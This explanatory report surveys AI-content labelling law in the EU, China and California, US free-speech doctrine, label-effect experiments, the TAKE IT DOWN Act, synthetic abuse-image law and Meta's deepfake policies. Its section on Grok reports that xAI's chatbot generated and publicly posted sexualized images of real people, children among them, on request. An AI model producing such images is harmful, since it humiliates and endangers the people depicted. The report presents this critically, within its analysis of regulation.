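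On July 24, shortly before the duties began, the EU published an amending law that changed the timetable, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Systems on the market before August 2 had until December 2, 2026 to start marking their output, while newer ones had to comply immediately, as Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains. The extension did not apply to the other duties. Providers that follow the code have until February 2, 2027 to make their watermark detectors work with one another's, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026).

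The experts published the final code on June 10, and the Commission approved it on July 8 as an adequate way to show compliance, according to Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). By November 18, 266 organizations had signed at least one of its two sections. The European Commission (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among them, but not xAI. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties but must explain how its own methods meet them. Fines for breaking the rules can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

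### Deepfakes, private users and satire

Europe's definition of a deepfake is broader than the usual one. Article 50 applies to AI-made images, audio and video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and falsely appear authentic. The Commission interprets "existing" to include things that could plausibly exist. A realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating employees therefore needs a label, as does an AI image that makes a product look better than it is, but an image of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not. A deepfake needs a label whatever the deployer's intentions.

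However, the duty does not apply to people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. The Commission's examples include individuals who post deepfakes on social media. A neighbor could therefore post an unlabeled AI video of the football club's treasurer pocketing cash. Defamation law would still apply, and the provider would still have to add its hidden marks. A local newspaper that made the same video would have to label it.

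Article 50 also does not cover fakes made without AI. The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to holding both kinds of fake to the same standard. It lists prominent markings on deceptive images, audio and video, however they were made, among the measures that very large platforms may take to reduce risks.

A lighter rule applies to deepfakes in evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works. The creator must still disclose the deepfake, but in a way that does not spoil the work. Under the code, the label can appear beside the video or in the credits. The lighter rule partly addresses Judge Mendez's objection to California's label.

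The word "evidently" limits the exception. The Commission says that content needs the ordinary label if its nature may be unclear to its audience, and that a work that both informs and entertains is treated as informative. Christopher Kohls's fake Harris advertisement would be a hard case, because his followers would recognize a joke that other viewers might miss. The rule most burdens satire that closely imitates real news and relies on the audience briefly believing it.

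### When human review removes the label

The rule for text is narrower and covers only what a deployer publishes to inform the public about matters of public interest, such as politics, health or consumer safety. An AI-written fantasy novel needs no label, and neither does a news summary that a chatbot writes for one user. Public-interest text is also exempt if it has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organization holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

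Europe holds AI text to a stricter standard than human text only if nobody has properly reviewed it and taken responsibility for it. Suppose a local newspaper uses AI to write an article about money missing from the football club. If an editor checks the article and the newspaper takes responsibility for it, the newspaper doesn't have to label it, but answers for any mistakes as it would for a reporter's. If nobody checks it, the newspaper must label it, even though a careless reporter could write the same article without a label.

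For a text to be exempt from labelling, the Commission expects a reviewer with relevant knowledge to examine the substance and at least check the facts. Correcting the grammar or quickly approving the text is not enough, and the exemption ends if AI makes substantive changes after the editor has signed off. An editor who knowingly prints a chatbot's answer as the newspaper's own without checking it has adopted the answer, but the newspaper would still need to label it.

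This is a sensible exemption. Much of the case for treating AI text differently is that nobody may have checked it or be accountable for it, and the exemption requires both a check and someone accountable. It also gives publishers a reason to check their AI-written articles, which requiring a label on everything would not.

Authorities may find it hard to disprove a false claim that a person reviewed AI-generated text. Publishers that sign the code must identify who is editorially responsible and document how they organize reviews, but do not have to record each review, as Freshfields notes. A website that posts hundreds of AI articles a day could name an editor who has read none of them. An authority would have to rely on signs such as the number of articles, the size of the staff and obvious errors. The Commission also wants contact details for the responsible person, role or organization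 to be public. This could be a problem for an anonymous professional blogger who checks every word but does not want an AI label.

An editor who reviews a deepfake and takes full responsibility for it must still label it as AI-generated. This rule makes sense because a deepfake looks like direct evidence of what happened, and the editor's approval does not make an invented scene real.

### China's and California's rules

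China's *Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* took effect on September 1, 2025. They require hidden marks in the metadata of AI-generated files and visible or audible labels on many types of content. Platforms must look for the hidden marks. They label a post as AI-generated if they find one, as possibly AI-generated if they find only the user's declaration, and as suspected AI-generated if they find only technical traces of AI.

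Users must declare AI content they post. The Measures contain no general exception for private individuals or for text that an editor has reviewed, so adopting AI text as one's own does not remove the duty to label it. A user can ask a provider for content without a visible label, but the provider must keep a record for at least six months. The hidden mark identifies the provider and carries a reference number for the content, which could help the authorities trace a fraudster or a critic of the government.

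California's laws are much narrower. Besides its 2019 bot law, the state passed the California AI Transparency Act in 2024. It covers large providers of image, audio and video generators, who must add a hidden mark, offer users the option of a visible one and supply a free detection tool. A 2025 amendment delayed the Act's start from January to August 2, 2026. The Act does not cover text, and so does not apply to most political argument.

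| Law | Content covered | Who must act | Visible or hidden mark | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50 | Chatbots, AI output in general, deepfakes, unreviewed public-interest text | Providers and professional users | Hidden on output; visible on deepfakes and text; notice from chatbots | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| China, 2025 Measures | Text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes | Providers, platforms, app stores and users | Both | No fines of their own; other laws apply |
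| California bot law | Deceptive bots in sales and elections | Whoever uses the bot | A clear notice avoids liability | None of its own; up to $2,500 per violation under unfair-competition law |
| California AI Transparency Act | Images, audio and video | Providers with over 1 million monthly users | Hidden required; visible optional for users | $5,000 per violation, counted daily |

### Why American courts distrust compelled labels

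European courts would probably ask whether a labeling duty is proportionate. American courts first ask what kind of statement the government is requiring, because the First Amendment also protects a speaker's choice not to say something.

The lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, but did not mention that they might have to pay court costs. The Supreme Court allowed the state to require that disclosure. A business has little interest in withholding uncontroversial facts about its own services, so a disclosure requirement need only be reasonably related to the government's aim of preventing deception. It also must not be unjustified or unduly burdensome.

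*National Institute of Family and Life Advocates (NIFLA) v. Becerra* (2018) showed the limits of that test. California required licensed pregnancy centers, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. The Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice was about the state's services and abortion is a controversial subject. California also required unlicensed centers to state that they were unlicensed. The Court still ruled against this requirement, although it concerned a plain fact about the centers themselves. The state had shown only a hypothetical harm, and a center with a two-word billboard might have had to add a 29-word notice in as many as 13 languages.

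FIRE, the free-speech organization, treats duties to disclose AI use as compelled speech and thinks existing laws on fraud and defamation cover the real harms. These duties also apply to honest speakers. A filmmaker who uses AI to recreate a historical speech and explains this in the narration has deceived nobody, but may still have to add the government's wording. Writers, by comparison, don't have to disclose that they used a ghostwriter. The objection has support in *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), where the US Supreme Court struck down a rule that made professional fundraisers tell donors what share of past donations had reached the charities. The Court held that being compelled to state facts can burden speech as much as being compelled to state opinions.

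Defenders of labels reply that "made with AI" is a fact about origin and favors no viewpoint, since the same words would appear on advertisements for both candidates. They can point to *American Meat Institute v. U.S. Department of Agriculture* (2014), in which a federal appeals court upheld labels stating where an animal was born, raised and slaughtered. The court applied *Zauderer* even though the labels were not meant to prevent deception. The Supreme Court also said in *Riley* that its decision did not stop a state from requiring fundraisers to disclose that they are professionals, which is similar to requiring a bot to disclose that it is a bot.

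This reply is convincing for a chatbot notice but weaker for a citizen's political video or a newspaper article, because neither is commercial advertising. The label's neutrality between candidates would counter a claim of viewpoint discrimination but not the objection to compelled speech, so a court might well apply strict scrutiny.

Hidden marks in images are easier to defend because they do not interrupt the message. The case for watermarking text is less clear, since a watermark can slightly change which words the model chooses. A provider that regards its chatbot's answers as its own speech could object to those changes.

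### Do labels change minds?

An AI label is less neutral if people take it as a warning that the content is false. Experiments suggest that whether they do depends partly on the kind of content labeled.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on 1,601 Americans in July 2024. Each participant read a message written by GPT-4o in favor of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and didn't tell the rest who wrote it.

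The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI label made almost no difference. Support rose 0.11 points more with the AI label than with no label, and about one point less than with the human label. Neither difference was statistically significant, even though 94.6 percent of the people who saw the AI label believed it. The results do not rule out that the label reduced persuasion by up to about 1.7 points, less than a fifth of the average increase.

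This was a favorable case for the AI messages. The researchers had corrected their factual errors, the words "expert AI model" are more flattering than the plain "AI" icon in Europe's code, and the participants had no strong opinions to defend. But Chen and colleagues had also found their chatbot equally persuasive whether it called itself a human or an AI. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which participants rated arguments labeled as AI-written less persuasive than identical ones labeled as human. However, people can rate an argument poorly and still be persuaded by it, so Gallegos and colleagues' before-and-after measure is better evidence.

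Labels seem to have more effect on news headlines and images. In a study of 4,976 people in the United States and Britain, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) found that people considered headlines less accurate and were less willing to share them when they were labeled "AI-generated," even if the headlines were true or a person had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labeling a headline false. A second experiment suggested that people were skeptical mainly because they assumed AI had written the whole article without human supervision.

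This is a good argument for labels that explain what AI did. Europe's first draft code would have required deployers to distinguish fully AI-generated content from AI-assisted content. The final version dropped this requirement but still offers optional icons for "generated" and "modified" content. According to Freshfields, icons with an explicit word such as "modified" were clearer and easier to notice in user tests.

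Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues (2025) tested labels on misleading AI-generated images in two experiments with 7,579 Americans. All the labels reduced belief in the claims that accompanied the images, but labels that stated only that AI had made the image had little effect on whether people intended to like or share the post.

### When unlabeled content looks more trustworthy

Labels on some posts can also change how people see the rest. In an experiment with 5,271 people, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues (2020) put fact-checkers' warnings on some false headlines. Participants believed those headlines slightly less but believed the false headlines without warnings more, presumably because they assumed that someone had checked those too. In a second experiment, marking some true headlines as verified removed this effect.

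Sandra Höltervennhoff and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 1,300 people in the United States and the EU and found that labels on AI-generated images made both true and false claims less believable. When some images carried labels, participants were also more likely to believe false claims illustrated with ordinary, unlabeled photographs.

This side effect matters because much deceptive content would have no label. Ordinary edits, such as the cropped video of Joe Biden in Italy, would not be labeled. Article 50 also exempts deepfakes by private individuals, and fraudsters can ignore it. Viewers may trust unlabeled content more as honest publishers label their AI content more carefully.

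One remedy is to verify genuine recordings as well. From 2028, California will require makers of new cameras and phones to let users attach a hidden record of origin to what they capture. But a photographer in danger may have good reasons not to attach one, so viewers should not treat a missing record as proof of a fake.

### What a label can achieve without reducing persuasion

Bontcheva and colleagues write that their labels are meant to tell people that a deepfake is artificial, not whether they can trust it. By that standard, the AI label tested by Gallegos and colleagues worked, because nearly everyone who saw the label believed it. There is no obvious reason why a sound argument for paying student athletes should be less persuasive because a model wrote it.

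Knowing that content came from AI can matter for other reasons. A lonely teenager may confide less in a companion after learning that no person is listening, and a customer may ask for a human before relying on a chatbot's promise about a refund. A label on a recording bears directly on the truth, since a viewer who learns that AI made a video of a politician taking a bribe no longer has direct evidence of the bribe. But in experiments by Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky (2026), deepfake confessions still influenced many people who had received a warning and believed it.

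Kovalchuk (2026), in *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*, argues that the new duties can improve accountability but cannot by themselves deal with the wider threats to European democracies. They will probably help most with accountability. If a fake recording of a football club's treasurer keeps its hidden marks, an investigator may be able to tell which company's system made it and ask that company for its records. The marks would not help if the person who made the recording had removed them. Even with the marks intact, the treasurer would still need defamation law to get the recording taken down or recover damages.

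## Sexual images made with AI and the Take It Down Act

An AI label does little to help someone whose classmates are passing around a fake nude picture of her, because the picture can humiliate her even if everyone knows that AI made it. Lawmakers have therefore mostly chosen to ban such pictures, and in most respects they treat them like real ones. The main American law is the *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, which President Trump signed in May 2025.

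### Real images and "digital forgeries"

The Act makes it a federal crime, in certain circumstances, to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online. "Intimate" essentially means showing nudity or sexual conduct. One offense covers authentic images. Another covers "digital forgeries", which are images made or altered with AI or any other technology and that a reasonable person could not tell from authentic ones. The same rule therefore applies to forgeries made with AI and those made with ordinary photo-editing software.

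| | Authentic image | Digital forgery |
|---|---|---|
| Adult: privacy or consent | The publisher knew, or should have known, that the person expected privacy when the image was made or obtained | The person did not consent to publication |
| Adult: other elements | The person had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in public or commercially; it is not a matter of public concern; publication causes harm or the publisher intends harm | The same |
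| Child under 18 | Intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse anyone sexually | The same |
| Maximum prison term for publishing | 2 years, or 3 if the image shows a child | The same |
| Maximum prison term for threatening to publish | 2 years, or 3 for a child | 18 months, or 30 months for a child |

The difference in the first row is sensible. Nobody can have expected privacy during a scene that never took place, so the Act's test for forgeries is consent instead.

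The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* also points out that the maximum penalty is higher for threats involving real images than for threats involving forgeries. This difference is harder to defend. Congress may have chosen it because a blackmailer with a real photograph can reveal something true. But a blackmailer who can make a convincing forgery needs only an ordinary photograph of the victim's face, so many more people are exposed to the threat, and relatives and employers may believe the forgery.

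The definition of a forgery may also have a gap. A defendant could argue that a picture with "made with AI" printed across it is distinguishable from an authentic one, even though the picture would still humiliate the woman in it.

State cases about real images are the best guide to whether the offenses would survive a First Amendment challenge. The supreme courts of Vermont, Illinois and Minnesota have upheld laws against publishing real sexual images without consent, largely because the laws protect privacy. That reasoning does not fully apply to a forgery, which reveals nothing private. Prosecutors would have to rely on other harms, such as damage to reputation and the sexual use of someone's likeness. The forgery offense would probably still be upheld because it is much narrower than California's failed law on political deepfakes. It excludes matters of public concern and images that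 nobody could mistake for real.

### Forty-eight hours to remove an image

Since May 19, 2026, the Act has also required websites and apps that mainly carry users' posts to remove intimate images on request. The person shown, or a representative, sends a signed request that identifies the image and states a good-faith belief that it is not consensual. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The duty covers both real and forged images, so the platform doesn't have to determine which kind it has been sent.

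The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces this duty. It sent warning letters to a dozen websites in May, according to Newsroom America (2026), and it invites victims to report companies that miss the deadline (FTC, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026).

Critics object more to the removal duty than to the crimes. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, criticizes Congress for passing the bill with almost no public debate despite serious concerns about free speech and due process. Fortune also reported fears that the bill's broad language could lead to censorship. The text partly supports these fears. A platform that removes a lawful picture in good faith is safe from lawsuits, while one that keeps an unlawful picture risks penalties, so a cautious company will remove pictures when in doubt. Unlike American copyright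 law, the Act gives users no procedure for contesting a removal.

The removal duty also lacks the exception for matters of public concern. Suppose a senator sends a lewd photograph of himself to an unwilling stranger, who posts it as evidence. The stranger may have committed no crime, but on a literal reading the platform must still remove the photograph if the senator asks. Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he planned to use the law himself, saying that nobody was treated worse online.

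A short deadline is still reasonable for these images because a victim cannot undo their spread, while a platform can restore a lawful picture later. Congress could keep the 48-hour deadline, add the missing exception, and let the person who posted the image contest its removal afterwards.

### What Grok did on X

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could give Grok, xAI's chatbot, a photograph of a real person and ask it in a few words to undress that person. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that Grok did this to children too. Grok often posted the resulting image publicly, in reply to the request.

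The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images to estimate that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. Vergnolle describes the 23,000 as a minimum number of child sexual abuse images, but not every sexualized picture of a child meets the legal definition. Many of the pictures of adults showed women in bikinis, and the Take It Down Act does not cover such pictures.

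X first put the responsibility on its users, saying in early January that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). The company then limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. By January 15 it had told Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, that it had introduced measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people, which Ofcom (2026) welcomed. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that still found explicit AI-generated material on Grok.

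Regulators have been slow to reach conclusions. According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom opened a case against X on January 12 and began testing X and Grok with its own accounts in February. In October it narrowed the case to illegal content, and it had not yet issued a provisional finding, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It can fine X up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Britain's data protection regulator is also investigating X and xAI.

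The European Commission opened its own case on January 26 under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. It had not decided the case by December 3. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok. One classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

In the United States, the Take It Down Act's removal duty did not take effect until four months after the pictures spread. California's attorney general opened an investigation in January and sent xAI a letter demanding that it stop. Minnesota later banned "nudification" tools, and xAI sued in July but failed to get the law suspended. Masnick (2026) despises such tools but thinks Minnesota's law is so badly drafted and overbroad that it is clearly unconstitutional.

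### From the user to the provider

X's first statement applied a parity standard to the user, since it treated asking for a picture like uploading one. But it treated Grok like a camera or a paintbrush. Grok is more like a photo retoucher who takes orders from strangers. If a customer brings in a picture of a colleague and asks for a nude version, a retoucher who agrees shares the blame, because the customer supplied only an ordinary photograph and a request, and the retoucher made everything sexual in the result.

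It is also more practical to focus on the provider than on the users, who were numerous, often anonymous and spread across many countries. The police could have reached only a few of them, while xAI could change what Grok would do for everyone at once. According to internal documents that Vergnolle cites, Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

Existing laws don't fit this kind of responsibility well. The Take It Down Act punishes people who "knowingly publish" an image, and no xAI employee looked at each picture before Grok posted it. After the first complaints, staff knew in general what Grok was doing, but a prosecutor would probably need to show more than that. The Act's removal duty also wouldn't apply to a company whose image generator doesn't host users' posts.

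Britain's Online Safety Act has a similar gap. It regulates what users share with one another and what search services show them. The Act covers a picture that Grok makes and posts on X, but Ofcom said in February that it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images. If a chatbot makes a picture without searching the internet and doesn't let users share it with one another, the Act generally regulates the picture only if it is pornographic, and then mainly by requiring age checks.

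### Europe's ban on the tools

The EU closed this gap for AI on December 2, 2026, when its AI Act began prohibiting systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Companies may not offer such systems in the EU, and nobody may use them there. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that removing these images afterwards, or being transparent about them, is "not nearly enough".

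Cuatrecasas explains that a provider breaks the rule if the system's intended purpose is to make such images, or if its design makes them reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not taken reasonable technical precautions. A deployer breaks the rule only by using a system for the specific purpose of making such material.

The second situation resembles the reasonable-care standard that Ayres and Balkin propose, since a company with good safeguards is not liable merely because one user got around them. That standard works better for image tools than for answers about guns or buildings, because a request to undress someone in a photograph is usually easy to recognize. But consent is harder to check, since an adult may want such a picture of herself.

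The ban is stricter for AI than for other tools, because it does not apply to someone who makes the same picture by hand in an editing program. A separate 2024 directive requires EU countries, by June 2027, to criminalize publishing manipulated sexual images that are likely to cause serious harm, whatever tool made them. European law is therefore moving toward the same rules for everyone who publishes such images, but stricter rules for companies whose tools use AI. The stricter rules are justified because forging a picture by hand takes skill and time, which limits how many people do it, and AI removes that limit.

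Enforcement will be difficult. Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the ten most-visited nudification websites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the day the EU's ban began. The ten sites had 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. They relied mainly on checkboxes and warnings asking users to confirm that they had consent. To avoid using anyone's photograph, Mantzarlis and a colleague tested the sites with an AI-generated picture of a person, and none rejected it because of its content. The test doesn't prove that the sites would have accepted a real person's photograph, although a checkbox could hardly be used to distinguish one from an AI-generated picture.

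Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule when it had not yet enforced the Digital Services Act against X. That criticism is fair in Grok's case, because X is a very large platform and had a duty to assess the risk. But small websites that only make fake nude images of people have no such duty, so a ban on the tool adds to the existing rules for them. The Commission has also asked Google, Apple and Meta what they do to keep such apps off their services.

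### Why American law is more lenient about children who do not exist

Wholly synthetic sexual images of children are the main exception to parity in the United States, where the law treats them more leniently than images of real children. The reason goes back to *New York v. Ferber* (1982), in which the Supreme Court allowed states to ban sexual images of children even when they are not obscene, because producing them requires abusing a child and circulating them prolongs the injury. In 1996 Congress extended the federal ban to images that only "appear to be" of a child.

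The Court struck down that extension in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). Justice Anthony Kennedy reasoned that *Ferber* depended on how the images were made, and that a virtual image records no crime and its production has no victim. The government argued that virtual images might encourage abusers or help them lure children. The Court answered that a mere tendency to encourage crime does not justify banning speech, and that the state can punish the luring itself. The government also feared that prosecutors could not prove that a picture showed a real child. The Court replied that the state may not suppress lawful speech to catch unlawful speech.

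The remaining option was obscenity law, which under *Miller v. California* (1973) covers material that appeals to a prurient interest in sex, is patently offensive and lacks serious value. In 2003 Congress passed a law against obscene images of child sexual abuse that applies even if no real child exists. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, a 2025 appeal over anime images, the Eighth Circuit rejected the argument that the First Amendment protects such images because the children in them are fictional.

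In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that the government generally may not punish people for possessing obscene material in their own homes. But in *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), it refused to extend that right to abuse images of real children.

Steven Anderegg's case in Wisconsin depended on this difference. Prosecutors charged him with producing, distributing and possessing images he allegedly made with Stable Diffusion, an AI image generator, and with sending some to a minor. A district judge dismissed the possession charge in 2025, and the Seventh Circuit agreed on August 25, 2026, according to LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026). PACT's *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally* explains that the ruling covers only possession at home of obscene images that show no particular child. The other charges remain pending,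 according to The Daily Wire.

In the past, people who had such material at home had usually received it from someone else, and receiving it is a separate crime, as Seaton's conviction shows. But someone who generates an image on a home computer hasn't received it from anyone, so the ruling's importance depends partly on whether courts allow people to be prosecuted for producing such material at home.

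*Ashcroft* left open whether the First Amendment protects sexual pictures made by altering photographs of real children. Several appeals courts have since denied them protection, because an identifiable child suffers when they circulate. Sexually explicit pictures that Grok made from photographs of real children would belong in this group.

### The case for reconsidering *Ashcroft*

Judge Lee, who wrote the Seventh Circuit's opinion, had "some concerns" about the lines the precedents draw but said the court was "not free to redraw them" (The Federalist, 2026). A colleague wrote separately that further guidance from the Supreme Court would help (Mealey's *7th Circuit*, 2026). Lyons, who generally favors protecting AI output, also thinks the Court should reconsider *Ashcroft*.

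The strongest new argument is that investigators may now spend time looking for a child who does not exist or fail to look for a real victim. In 2002, the difficulty of telling real images from virtual ones was mostly hypothetical. AI also weakens Kennedy's premise that production involves no victim. In 2023, researchers at Stanford found more than a thousand images of real abuse in a public dataset that developers had used to train image generators. If a model was trained on such images, its output may depend partly on real abuse, even when it shows no real child.

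The Court could accept either argument without bringing back the 1996 law. Kennedy worried that the law could apply to serious films in which adult actors play teenagers. A law limited to sexually explicit images indistinguishable from photographs of real children would not cover drawings or most films. The argument from training data supports an even narrower rule against training models on abuse images.

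### Why British law needs no real child

Britain adopted something close to parity long before generative AI. In 1994 Parliament extended its ban on indecent photographs of children to "pseudo-photographs", which are images that look like photographs, however they were made. Possessing one is a crime, even at home, and prosecutors need not show that a real child exists. British courts have no equivalent of *Stanley*, and protecting children is a strong justification under the European proportionality test.

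British law also goes further than the Take It Down Act in protecting adults. It already prohibited sharing, or threatening to share, an intimate image without consent, including AI-generated images. Since February 6, 2026, creating or requesting one has also been a crime, according to Ofcom. British law thus treats making the image as a wrong to the person shown, while someone who makes a forgery of a colleague and shows it to nobody has not broken the Take It Down Act. In September, Ofcom warned platforms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures to stop illegal intimate images and deepfakes from spreading.

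### Where the way an image was made matters

Publishing a real intimate picture takes away a person's control over who sees her body. A forgery does not expose her body, but it puts her likeness in a sexual image without her consent, and people may believe it is real. In either case, she may lose a job or be afraid to go to school. These harms arise because people share the image and recognize her, so it matters little whether someone made it with a camera, an editing program or AI. The same is true of a threat to publish an image, since the victim's fear depends on what other people would see and believe.

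How a sexual image was made can matter more when it shows a child. A photograph of abuse records a crime against a child, and each new viewer adds to the injury. A picture altered to show a real child injures that child because people can recognize them, much as a forgery injures an adult. A wholly synthetic picture has no identifiable victim, unless the model that made it was trained on images of real abuse. When there is no such victim, the case against the picture rests on dangers to other children and to investigations. A legislature can reasonably think these dangers serious enough for a ban, as Britain's did, but they differ in kind from the harm that justified the law in *Ferber*.

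## How Meta and other platforms treat AI-generated posts

The First Amendment does not bind platforms, so they can try stricter rules for AI posts, and drop them, without persuading a court. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has tried several versions since 2020. Its Oversight Board, which Meta created and finances to review its decisions, has published long explanations of what went wrong. The Board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but its recommendations do not.

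### The Biden video and the case for judging harm

In January 2020 Facebook banned videos that AI had made or altered if they were likely to convince an ordinary viewer that someone had said words they never said. The ban exempted parody and edits that only cut words or changed their order. It therefore covered a video that used a senator's cloned voice to convey a false message, but not one that spliced the senator's real speech to convey the same message.

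A seven-second clip of President Biden showed the weakness of this rule. In October 2022, Biden put an "I Voted" sticker above his adult granddaughter's chest, where she had told him to put it, and kissed her on the cheek. In May 2023, a Facebook user posted a version that looped the moment of contact so that he seemed to be groping her, with a caption calling him a "sick pedophile". Meta left it up, and in February 2024 the Oversight Board agreed that the clip did not break the rule, because it had not been altered with AI, it misrepresented Biden's actions rather than his words, and the loop was too obvious to fool most viewers.

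But the Board called the policy "incoherent". It argued that Meta should first decide which harms it wants to prevent, such as interference with voting, and then cover any content that causes them. Experts told the Board that edits made without AI were common, since most phones can edit video, and could be just as misleading. The counts from the 2024 elections, in which ordinary "cheap fakes" far outnumbered AI ones, support this view.

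A defender of the old rule could argue that AI makes realistic fakes easy to produce, so its use is a reasonable sign of danger. That is a poor reason to treat two individual posts differently, because a reviewer can judge whether each one deceives. The argument is stronger when the problem is the number of posts.

Meta's Oversight Board thought that removing a misleading video was usually excessive. It judges Meta by the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which requires restrictions on expression to have clear rules, a legitimate aim and a proportionate effect. European courts apply a similar test. The Board said that protecting users from deception does not justify restricting expression unless the deception risks some further harm. It advised Meta to extend its policy to audio and to content showing people doing things they had not done, to apply the policy regardless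 of how the content was made, and to label deceptive media that broke no other rule.

### Meta's three labels

Meta announced in April 2024 that it would label much more content, and in July it stopped removing videos solely under the old rule. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* describes the Board's advice as a recommendation to label "AI-altered media", although the Board had asked for labels regardless of method. The system that Meta built reflects both versions. According to the Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict*, it has three labels:

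- **AI Info** tells users that content involves AI. Meta adds it automatically only to still images, when their metadata indicates AI. Video and audio get it if the person who posts them discloses the AI.
- **High Risk** is for digitally created or altered media that are particularly likely to deceive the public about something important, whether or not anyone used AI.
- **High Risk AI** has the same test but also requires reliable signs of AI.

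Only Meta's in-house policy teams can apply the two High Risk labels. None of the labels reduces a post's reach on Facebook, but users may see a warning before they share a labeled post.

AI Info is therefore an asymmetric rule about information, while the High Risk labels follow the Oversight Board's view that the harm a post may cause matters more than how it was made. In November 2025, for example, the Board considered protest footage to which someone had added chants supporting the former Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte. About 100,000 people had seen it. The Board let it stay up but said Meta should have given it a High Risk label, according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board is fine with leaving manipulated content on Facebook*.

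### How the Board has judged AI posts since then

The video in the Israel-Iran case appeared on June 15, 2025, two days into the countries' 12-day war. A Facebook page with 161,000 followers, which claimed to be a news source, posted it as live footage of ruined buildings in Haifa. Agence France-Presse had already identified a very similar video as AI-made. Six users reported the post nine times, and Meta's software queued it for fact-checkers, but nobody reviewed it. More than 700,000 people viewed the post.

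In March 2026 the Board decided that the video should have had a High Risk AI label. The Board did not require Meta to remove the video, because it was unlikely to lead to imminent violence. Some members thought that a label alone was too weak during a war and that Meta should also have stopped recommending the video. Meta had told the Board that too much time had passed for a label to be useful, but this was a weak defense because Meta had caused the delay.

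When the Oversight Board orders removal, it generally relies on a rule that also covers human posts. The clearest example is *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, decided in September 2026. The video showed a Labour councillor in Scotland apparently saying that refugees were welcome even if they committed rape. She reported the video, but nobody at Meta reviewed it. A majority of the Board found that it broke Meta's ban on hateful conduct by accusing refugees as a group of serious sexual crimes. A minority replied that the video targeted the councillor's supposed opinions, and that political speech deserves more tolerance.

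This outcome applies the same standard to AI and human speech, but it gives the councillor herself little protection. The majority removed the video because of what it implied about refugees. If the fake had shown her announcing an unpopular tax, the majority's reasoning would have led to a label rather than removal. Meta's bullying rules did not help her either, because they protect public figures less than private people.

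A second case decided that day involved a private person, a young volunteer who campaigned on women's health. Someone had altered a news interview to show her announcing an official health appointment and giving advice about eating while she ate junk food. Meta has a rule against "unwanted manipulated imagery" of private adults, but according to Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026), the company thought the rule did not cover invented conduct. This gap was strange because the Board had criticized the 2020 policy for ignoring invented actions. The Board ordered Meta to remove this video too. In *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*, an Instagram case, the Oversight Board had also asked for stronger protection for women who are not public figures.

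The Oversight Board made nine recommendations across the two September cases and called Meta's rules "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" (Constantin, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*).

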